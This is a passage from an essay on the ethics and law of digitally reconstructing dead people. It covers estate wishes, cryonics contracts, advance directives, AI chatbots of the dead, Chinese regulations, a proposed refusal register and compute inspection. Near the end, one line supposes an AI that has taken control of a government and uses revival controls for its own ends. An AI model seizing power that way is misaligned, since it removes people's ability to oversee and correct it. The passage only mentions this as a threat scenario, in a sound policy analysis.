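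The bigger failure involved people who had never heard of Robin Williams's trust. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda asked the public to "just stop sending me AI videos of Dad" (TheWrap, *Robin Williams’ Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos*). She called the videos "TikTok slop puppeteering" and said they were not what he would want (Smith (2025), *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*).

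The trust controls what the foundation may license. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court* describes the California law behind it as dealing with merchandise and advertising, so a fan who makes a video for fun is probably outside both the trust and the law. His lawyers wrote rules for the only people who could have broken them in 2014, when making a convincing digital Williams required a studio, and studios ask for licences. By 2025, a fan could make one with an app.

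### Copies, agents, money and time

| Wish | Copies | Who had them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka: burn the papers | Many, in several hands | Brod, who wanted to publish | He published them |
| Kafka: the last notebooks | Apparently one | Diamant, who opposed publication | She kept them and the Gestapo took them |
| Pratchett: destroy the drafts | Apparently one drive | Wilkins, who accepted the wish | He destroyed them |
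| Williams: no commercial use for 25 years | Countless films and recordings | A charity and studios, but also the public | Strangers made AI videos |

The one clear success was Pratchett's, which involved a single copy and a loyal agent, Wilkins, who destroyed it. Diamant was also loyal and held the only copy, but she didn't destroy all of it. Money explains these outcomes less well than one might expect. Wilkins crushed ten unpublished Pratchett works even though they would have sold very well, and Brod decided to publish Kafka when Kafka was still an obscure author.

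A ban on reconstruction is more likely to be broken the longer the data exists, because every new custodian has to obey it, whereas the data only has to be destroyed once. Suppose the teacher's archive passes to a new custodian every thirty years, and each has a 90 per cent chance of respecting her directive (both figures are invented). Four custodians would hold the archive between 2030 and 2150, and the chance that all four respect the directive is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If five people hold separate copies and each copy passes down its own line of custodians, the chance that nobody breaks the directive is 0.66⁵, or about 12 per cent.

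These wishes also came from famous men. Hardly anyone will want to exploit a retired teacher's archive, but if someone did, her daughter could not shame them in the international press as Robin Williams's daughter Zelda could.

### The nearest thing to a revival contract

Alcor, a non-profit organisation in Arizona, freezes people who hope to be revived. Its paperwork shows how much a custodian is willing to promise them about revival, but it can't show how a custodian would treat someone who refused to be revived.

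Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, the organisation will try to revive a member once it judges in good faith that the person can be "satisfactorily revived and rehabilitated" and that the cost is practical. Alcor decides what counts as satisfactory. Members use the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* to choose whether to freeze the whole body or just the head, what to do if the remains are badly damaged, whom to contact if storage is in danger, and how much to keep confidential. The addendum has no space for conditions on revival.

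In Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, the organisation promises "good faith efforts" to follow these choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether it does. Several other terms weaken the member's position further:

- Alcor can amend the agreement on thirty days' written notice to the member.
- It owes members no fiduciary duty, the duty that makes a trustee put someone else's interests first.
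- It may hand the remains to an organisation with different policies, whose good faith it does not guarantee, though it intends to do so only if it can't continue itself.
- It may stop preserving someone whatever preferences that person stated.
- The agreement gives no rights to anyone outside it, so a friend of the member would have trouble enforcing it.

Alcor members can also write a Statement of Revival Preferences. Most submit one, but Alcor can't guarantee that it will follow it so many years in the future, according to an Alcor representative quoted by a commenter on the online proposal *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*.

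Alcor has decent reasons for this caution, since it doesn't know what revival will involve, what the law will allow or how much money will be left. If a member insisted on being revived in an Arizona hospital and Arizona no longer had hospitals, the member might never be revived. Alcor also takes written instructions seriously when they tell it to preserve someone. In one case report, Alcor describes getting a member's cremation stopped after it had begun, checking with the member's lawyer, and recovering the remains because the paperwork required it.

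Instructions not to preserve may be followed less reliably. One applicant wrote on an internet forum that they had asked Alcor not to freeze them if their brain was badly damaged, and to let their spouse decide doubtful cases. A representative replied that a standard option covered this, but it did not. When the applicant insisted, the representative sent back a "slightly" changed version that asked Alcor to preserve any remains of the brain "regardless of the severity of the damage", and the applicant felt misled.

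This is one person's account, and other members offered innocent explanations. The representative may have skimmed the request and defaulted to lawyer-approved wording. Brains deteriorate quickly after death, so staff can't wait for a spouse to answer the phone. Relatives have fought Alcor before, and a spouse who secretly hated the idea could sue. Some members had found the staff helpful. The applicant accepted much of this and decided to simplify the conditions and continue.

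Even on the innocent reading, an overworked organisation responded to an unusual refusal by providing its usual service. The teacher should expect the same from any archive that agrees to hold her records, because archives exist to keep things. If Alcor runs out of money, it will look for another organisation to take the remains, and if it can't find one, it will try to preserve them chemically. She needs the archive to do the opposite by default and delete her records if it can't find a successor willing to accept the directive. She should also ask that the archive be bound by a trustee's duty instead of promising good-faith efforts, and that her enforcer have the right to sue.

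### Consent with conditions

Someone who fears only bad revivals can allow revival on certain conditions. The most important is a guaranteed power to end the revival, which the teacher could write into her directive. If the guarantee holds, a revival may still go badly, but the person can't be trapped in it.

The earlier invented figures, in which a tenth of benign revivals are botched, can illustrate how useful a condition could be. Suppose that, of the revivers who would obey a total ban, a condition turns away 80 per cent of those who would botch the revival, because they can't meet it, and 10 per cent of the competent, because they find it too much trouble.

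| Directive (all figures invented) | Good revivals | Botched | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,370 | 930 | 700 |
| Conditional | 7,560 | 210 | 700 |
| Total ban | 270 | 30 | 700 |

The condition prevents 720 botched revivals but also 810 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a botched revival is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a good one is good. The threshold for the total ban was nine times. Neither prevents any of the 700 hostile revivals. The condition's advantage over the ban depends entirely on how well it separates competent revivers from incompetent ones.

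A guarantee of this kind is hard to write because the reviver has to give it before the teacher exists to check it, and the reviver controls the machine she will run on. If she stops one running copy, the reviver can start another from the file. The reviver could also alter her mind so that she never wants to stop running. The guarantee is therefore worth having only if it covers every copy and backup, and if someone independent of the reviver can inspect the system, speak to her in private and act on her request.

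A right to leave should also offer more than an off switch. A person who wakes in an unfamiliar century might be terrified for a week and glad of her new life a year later. If she could first pause the simulation, get help, or move to a different custodian, she wouldn't have to make an irreversible choice while frightened. People are trapped mostly because one party has power over them, and a right to leave addresses that directly.

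A long list of conditions can contradict itself. When a cryonicist posted a draft of their revival preferences online, a reader replied that two lines seemed to conflict, leaving it unclear whether to upload the cryonicist or preserve the brain. A reviver in 2150 couldn't ask the cryonicist which line they meant. The teacher should keep her conditions few, say which one takes priority if they conflict, and say that a reviver who can't tell whether a condition is met should wait.

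### If someone revives her anyway

Suppose a laboratory ignores the teacher's directive and revives her, and she finds she likes being alive. Her executor's successor then presents her written refusal and asks the laboratory to delete her.

Philosophers have argued over a similar conflict in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real woman called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted the same picture repeatedly, and read mystery novels without following the plot. Dworkin supposed that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. He asked whether doctors should treat her if she then developed such an illness.

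Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. Margo could no longer form or revise such convictions, so her earlier ones were still the ones that counted. Treating her contrary to them would violate her autonomy, however much she enjoyed her days.

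The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't live by a grand conception of their lives, and that those who sign such documents may have a poor idea of what dementia is like. She argued that doctors should protect the current patient's interest in going on living. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes a patient so much that she is no longer the person who signed, in which case it is hard to see why the signer should have authority over her.

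Dworkin's argument about Margo doesn't apply to the revived teacher, even though both women are content with a life that their earlier selves refused. His argument depends on Margo's having lost the ability to make such decisions, and a successful revival restores that ability. Doctors use an advance directive only when a patient can't decide for herself, and a competent patient can revoke hers. If the revived teacher is the woman who signed the directive, she can change her mind. If she is someone new, the directive expresses another person's wishes and has no authority over her life. Either way, the directive doesn't bind her, and Dworkin has no reason to disagree with Dresser about her.

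The comparison also fails because doctors who withhold treatment from Margo let an illness take its course. Deleting the teacher's mind would destroy a healthy person who has asked to live, which looks like killing her if she has experiences.

Cohen retells the much older story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release when he heard the Sirens. Cohen says they were right to obey the earlier order because the song had produced the later wish and granting it would have killed him. In the teacher's case, however, the earlier instruction is the deadly one.

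A reviver can edit a mind in ways no Siren could, and might have made the revived woman say she was happy. That is a reason to get her away from the reviver and ask her again, but not to delete her, because a manipulated person is still a person and her wish to live may be her own.

The difficult case is a revived person too damaged to make decisions. Here Dworkin and Dresser do disagree. If she is content, Dresser's view seems the better guide, because the teacher knew even less about life as a damaged reconstruction than Margo could have known about dementia. If she is suffering, her carers should relieve the suffering first. They may be able to pause the system while someone works out how to repair it, which Margo's doctors could not do. A pause must have an end date and an independent overseer, or it becomes a way of storing her indefinitely.

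### A ban on creating, not an order to destroy

The last clause of the teacher's directive already limits her refusal to the creation of a revived person. Cloning bans work in the same way: a country can imprison a doctor who produces a cloned baby, and nobody thinks that it should then kill the baby. The directive's force against a particular system therefore depends on whether anyone has yet come into existence:

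- If a reviver has assembled a model and never run it, deleting it ends no one's experiences, and the directive can fairly demand it.
- If a chatbot imitates her and almost certainly feels nothing, deletion is again the right remedy.
- If a system is running and may have experiences, the directive no longer justifies deletion. Someone who can't tell should pause it rather than delete it, because a pause is the mistake that people can correct.
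- If a reviver has switched off a mind that has already lived, the stored file may be all that is left of a person, so it deserves more protection than a model nobody has run.

To avoid rewarding a reviver who acts quickly enough to put the result beyond the directive's reach, a court could take away what the reviver wanted. It could remove the teacher from the laboratory's control, seize the research and any profits, and punish the people responsible. It could also order them to delete the source archive once the teacher had a copy.

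She would be owed an independent representative from the first day, and a truthful account of who revived her, why, and what her earlier self had written about it. She would also need somewhere to run that the reviver can't switch off, paid for by the reviver. Nobody should copy, alter or exhibit her without her agreement. She should be free to use the teacher's name or choose another, and to refuse contact with descendants who want their great-grandmother back. If she says she doesn't want to continue, that is her own present decision, and the directive doesn't make it for her. The people around her should find out whether fear, pain or the way she has been treated is behind it, and change what they can.

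No court could order any of this today, because the law treats a running program as property.

Her wish to live also raises the question of whether she can cancel the directive for other reconstructions. She can if she is the original teacher, but otherwise she can agree only to copies of herself and has no right to license new reconstructions of a dead woman. Either way, there is reason to be cautious about letting her cancel it, because a reviver who needed only one reconstruction to revoke the directive would run hundreds of slightly different versions until one agreed. The teacher can prevent this by writing in the directive that no reconstruction of her can lift the ban on making others.

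## Controlling who can reconstruct people

The teacher has a directive, but her brother died in 2019 without leaving instructions, and his messages are still in a cloud account that nobody has closed. He can no longer delete them or forbid their use, but controls on the technology could still protect him because they restrict what a reviver can do to anyone.

Anyone who wants to reconstruct a person needs records of them, a model that can turn those records into an imitation or a mind, and enough computing power to run it. Governments and companies can intervene at each of these points, and also once a mind is running. So far, most of the rules cover services that imitate people.

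### Access to the archives

In the early nineteenth century, grave robbers in Britain and Ireland sold corpses to medical schools in what was known as the "resurrection trade". *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar trade in dead people's data. It quotes a Dublin professor who told his students that they could not be punished for taking a body, but that taking even a stocking with it was "a hanging matter". The legal protection of the brother's archive has a similar gap. A thief who breaks into the account commits a crime, but a company that buys the files from a bankrupt storage firm may break no law.

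Cunneen and colleagues propose data trustees to look after people's records, and a donor card for people who want to donate their data. A trustee could let historians search the brother's messages without giving them a copy. This would allow most research while leaving a reviver little to work from. But the proposal also supports a right to trade one's digital remains, so an archive could be sold to someone who would misuse it. A trustee with a million archives would also attract thieves who wouldn't target a single family's.

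Some of the most intimate archives have very little protection. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Noé Campo, who built the companion chatbot Seewa AI in three weeks, can read every conversation on it. People may tell such a chatbot things they tell nobody else, so its logs could be very useful to someone trying to reconstruct them.

China has begun to restrict this kind of access. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 generally forbid companion services from giving users' conversations to third parties without consent, and require them to let users delete their chats (full translation by a Tokyo law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026)). In September the Supreme People's Court added guidance on training data, which 刘 (2026) summarises in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. Developers may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within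 reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. A refusal therefore has some force, but this doesn't help the brother, who never made one.

### What companies forbid

Companies can refuse to let customers imitate the dead. After a man used the website Project December to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée, OpenAI temporarily cut off the site's access to its GPT-3 model. Spitale and Germani report that OpenAI was concerned about bots that mimic real people without explicit consent. Project December switched to its own models and still offers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee.

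Soon after releasing its video app Sora in autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would let rights holders opt in to AI depictions, according to The Public's Radio. But users could still depict dead celebrities by default, as University of Miami Law Review's *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out. OpenAI defended this by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It said representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to exclude those figures, but Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that it did not define "recently".

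Later that month Bernice King objected to videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI paused the use of his likeness and issued a joint statement with his estate, which Fortune (2025) quotes. The statement let authorised representatives and estate owners opt out, and this time the quoted wording did not limit the opt-out to recent deaths. OpenAI still enforced the rule only after somebody complained. The rule was also for public figures, which the brother was not, and nobody manages his estate.

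OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora (AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026)). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day and 24 September as the end of access for outside developers. The company's stated reasons were focus and the demand for computing power, not a new policy on the dead (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026)). The opt-out ended with the product, so an estate that had used it would have to make a new request to every other video generator. The closure also did not remove copies of videos that people had already saved.

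The case of Jennifer Crecente shows that a company can fail to enforce a clear rule. Her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. In October 2024 a Google alert led her father, Drew, to a Character.AI chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that the bot's biography called her a video game journalist, possibly because software had confused her with her uncle Brian, a former video game journalist. Her father emailed Character.AI, her uncle posted about the bot on X, and the company announced the same day that it was deleting it. By then the bot had received 69 inquiries, according to The Daily Dot.

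Character.AI already prohibited impersonation, and a spokesperson said it used blocklists and looked for violations itself, but it missed this bot. Crecente found it only because he runs a charity in his daughter's name and tracks mentions of her online. He asked the company to block any further attempts to recreate her. A blocklist may miss such attempts if users misspell her name. The company's guidelines still banned impersonation in May 2026 (ConductAtlas (2026)).

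The alert found the bot because it used Jennifer Crecente's name, but the bot seems to have contained nothing else about her except her photograph. A private chatbot called "Dad", built from a man's real messages, would contain far more information about him, and a search for his name would not find it.

Companies also differ in what they allow. In a small preliminary test, van Kempen and colleagues found that ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person while Replika, a companion app, agreed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that when popular platforms became stricter, banned users turned to uncensored alternatives. Indicator reports that Brigham and colleagues found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for avatars that could look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't".

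### China's binding rules

The July rules in China apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must send regulators a safety assessment when they launch such a service, and also for any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check these assessments and act against apps that break the rules. Regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect a provider's premises. They can also suspend a service and, where no other law sets a penalty, fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it has harmed someone's life or health. Large companies probably worry more about suspension than about the fines. Some of the biggest developers had started switching off AI characters before the rules took effect, according to Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль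 над ИИ* (2026).

However, the rules mainly protect the user. Services may not offer children virtual relatives, and they must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. No article mentions the dead or specifically requires the consent of the person imitated. An earlier draft, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes, would have banned services from simulating elderly users' relatives, but the final version dropped the ban. A widow can therefore talk to a copy of her husband even if he strongly objected to the idea. The rules also cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a laboratory that revived him in private.

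The Supreme People's Court's guidance gives the dead more protection. Under it, using AI to make a recognisable replica of someone without their consent infringes their rights (Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026)). Close relatives can sue if someone makes or uses a dead person's digital image without authority and damages the dead person's name, likeness or reputation (央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026)). 刘 adds that courts can issue injunctions against AI providers as well as users, and that a provider is liable if it ignores a notice about infringing content. But enforcement again depends on relatives, who may be dead or may have commissioned the replica themselves.

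A third set of rules, still in draft, would require explicit consent before anyone used a person's likeness or voice to create a digital human, according to China Daily. *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026) explains that the rules would cover individual users and technology suppliers as well as the services themselves. The public consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a serious risk arose, a service would have to suspend or end its operations and deregister the virtual human, which is sensible for a chatbot but not for a being with experiences.

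### Consent checks and licences for revival

Nobody wrote these rules with revival in mind. The Anatomy Act of 1832 is a better starting point for controlling reconstruction. It helped to end Britain's trade in stolen corpses by requiring anatomists to have a licence, appointing inspectors and giving medical schools a legal supply of bodies. People could refuse dissection in advance, but the legal supply came largely from workhouses, where poor people died with nobody to claim them.

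A licensing scheme for revival could repeat that mistake by letting approved researchers use archives that nobody had claimed, such as the brother's. It should therefore follow an opt-in rule. Spitale and Germani describe a proposal to require "mutual consent" for chatbots of dead people, meaning that both the dead person and the user must have agreed. For revival, the licensing body would have to check that the dead person had consented before the reviver built anything.

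The reviver would also have to show that it could repair a damaged mind, give the revived person an independent representative and a way out, and pay to keep her running if the company failed. It could not prove all of this in advance, because a new method has no safety record. The first people revived should therefore be volunteers who accepted that risk in writing.

### How a register of refusals would work

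The register proposed by Harbinja and colleagues could handle one part of the consent check. Suppose the teacher registers her refusal and, years after her death, a customer uploads her messages to a company and orders a reconstruction.

1. When she registers, the teacher proves who she is. Without this step, a son could forge a refusal to stop his sister from commissioning a chatbot.
2. The register stores her names, including her maiden name, and her date of birth.
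3. When the company receives the order, it sends the register the name and birth date of the person in the archive.
4. The register replies that it has a refusal, a conditional consent or no entry. It also tells the teacher's enforcer that somebody asked.

The third step is the weakest. If the teacher shares her name with 5,000 people (an invented figure) whose birth dates are spread over sixty years, there is about a one in five chance that at least one of them was born on the same day as her. The company might then turn away a customer whose mother had wanted to come back. A dishonest customer can also give a false name. To catch this, the company would have to work out who wrote the messages, as Lermen and colleagues' agents did with forum accounts. The register could store a sample of her voice or DNA for comparison, but that would give a reviver another trace to use.

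Nobody should be able to download the list. California's deletion site sends brokers scrambled identifiers, but scrambling alone would not hide names and birthdays for long. A million likely names and the roughly 22,000 birth dates in sixty years make about 22 billion combinations. An ordinary gaming computer could scramble them all in under a minute and compare the results with a stolen list. The register can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each entry, so that only the register can check a name. It would then have to protect the key for as long as the list mattered and limit how many names each company could look up.

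If the list leaked, it would identify people who feared being revived. A cruel reviver might choose them for that reason, and a government might suspect them of hiding something. The danger is greatest if the government that runs the register becomes hostile, because it already has the key.

An opt-in rule, under which nobody may reconstruct a person without their recorded consent, avoids most of this. The register would list only people willing to return, so those who refuse wouldn't have to be on any list. The register would still be worth stealing, because the people on it are the most likely to have kept good archives, but they would have joined knowing that risk.

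### Inspecting large computing sites

Some reconstructors won't apply for a licence, and inspectors would have to find them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that computing power is easier to control than data or software. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and big data centres are hard to hide. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that the chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could check the developer's account of it.

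Both works are about ordinary AI, and inspectors looking for revived people would have a harder job. Without an accepted test for experience, the law would have to use another criterion to define what it restricts, such as whether a model was built to reproduce a particular person's mind.

Running one mind may also take too little computing power for anyone to notice. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, given the right software. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do roughly that many. The estimate is very uncertain and doesn't cover what experience requires, but if it is roughly right, somebody could run a revived person on a computer at home.

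Inspection is more promising against revivers who run millions of minds, and perhaps against reconstruction itself. Finding the mind that fits the brother's messages might require testing an enormous number of candidates, which would need a large site even if running the finished mind did not. Inspectors would have to catch the reconstructor during this search, because afterwards the file could run almost anywhere. Nobody could hide Turchin and Chernyakov's computer, which would run on a large part of the Sun's energy, but its owner could probably ignore inspectors.

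### Rights for minds that are already running

If all of these controls fail, the law could still protect the revived person. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman hold that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon. They also argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they don't think consent is always enough, because a developer could design a mind to agree, or make a vast number of copies of one unusually compliant individual.

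That point applies to revived people. If a company could revive a thousand people and copy the one who objected least, a rule against making people work without their consent would not prevent exploitation. The law would also have to limit copying and forbid editing people to make them agree.

Bostrom and Shulman also recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, so that future people could give them better lives. This might give a revived person a second chance after mistreatment. But a stored copy of her whole mind would be far more useful to a hostile reviver than any archive of messages. She should decide whether to keep one, and she should be able to encrypt it or have it destroyed.

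Legal protection for digital minds must explicitly cover reconstructions of the dead, or experimenters will reconstruct people from old archives instead. The law gives digital minds no rights, and Idaho and Utah have ruled out one way of granting them by passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Rights would also be hard to enforce, because a person running on a private computer can't go to the police. The law could require licensed sites to give each resident a private line to an outside representative, but a criminal wouldn't install one.

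### Keeping cruel people out of power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann consider how to keep people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative traits away from power. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who probably had such traits and did enormous harm. Their suggestions include developing tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, using them to screen candidates for powerful positions, and strengthening political checks and balances.

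Screening political candidates for malice would reduce a danger that licensing can't, because a dictator who wanted to torment the dead could license himself. But nobody yet has a test that a clever candidate couldn't cheat, and a government could misuse one to disqualify its rivals. Screening would also miss a well-meaning head of government who approved a simulation of the twentieth century without considering who would suffer in it. Checks and balances help against both cruel and careless leaders because they give other people a chance to object.

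### A company, a criminal and a government

Suppose a law-abiding company receives an order to revive the brother. It looks for his consent, finds none and refuses. If it overlooked the consent requirement, its licensing body could stop the project, and if that failed too, the brother would have rights once revived. The controls work well against such a company, though it can still do harm through a mistaken match or a loophole.

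A criminal with a stolen archive and an open-weight model can ignore consent rules and avoid app stores. In 2026, such a person can make a private chatbot of the brother and authorities probably won't find out, though a court can act if the criminal publishes it. Revival might be harder to hide if reconstruction needs a large computing site, but that protection would end once someone released a finished tool that ran on a small one. After that, guarding the archive would be the most important protection.

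The controls don't stop a hostile government, or an AI that has taken control of one, because it would write the rules itself. They may even help it, since it could order data trustees to hand over their archives, read the register and send the inspectors after its competitors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a million possible futures contain 700 hostile revivals: 400 carried out by careless companies and laboratories, 100 by criminals and 200 by rulers.

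| Hostile reviver (all figures invented) | Without controls | Share stopped | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless companies and laboratories | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| Criminals | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Rulers, human or AI | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 56% | 310 |

The controls prevent more than half of the hostile revivals, but rulers now carry out almost two thirds of those that remain.

### Wanted revivals and concentrated power

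People who hope to return can object that regulators would be too cautious, because an official will face an inquiry for approving a disastrous revival but hardly any blame for leaving a thousand willing people dead. If the controls also stop 80 per cent of the 930 botched benign revivals and a quarter of the 8,370 good ones, they prevent 1,134 terrible outcomes, including the 390 hostile ones, but also about 2,090 good revivals. The controls are then worthwhile if a terrible outcome is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a good revival is good.

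The harm may be smaller than it looks, because many of those revivals would only be delayed, as long as somebody preserved the archives. But a dead woman's husband may die before she is revived, and an archive could easily be lost during a century of delay. A licensing law could reduce these harms by setting deadlines for decisions and letting applicants appeal.

The danger of concentrated power is harder to address. In the table, the controls prevent 390 hostile revivals, but that benefit would disappear if they also made it so much easier for rulers to revive people that the rulers' total rose from 200 to 590. A central store of archives could have that effect, and so could a licensing system that confined knowledge of how to revive people to a state laboratory.

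A hostile state could seize archives and computers with or without controls, as a defender of controls can point out, but seizing the archives takes longer if thousands of families and libraries hold them than if one trustee does. Dividing the controls among separate bodies would also slow a seizure. The body that grants licences should not also run the register or hold anyone's data, and inspectors could check how a site uses its chips without copying the minds on it.

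Some controls add much less to a ruler's power than others. An opt-in rule doesn't require a list of people who refuse reconstruction, and rights for digital minds give a revived person claims against the government as well as companies. A hostile ruler could repeal both, but would not gain an archive or a list of names.
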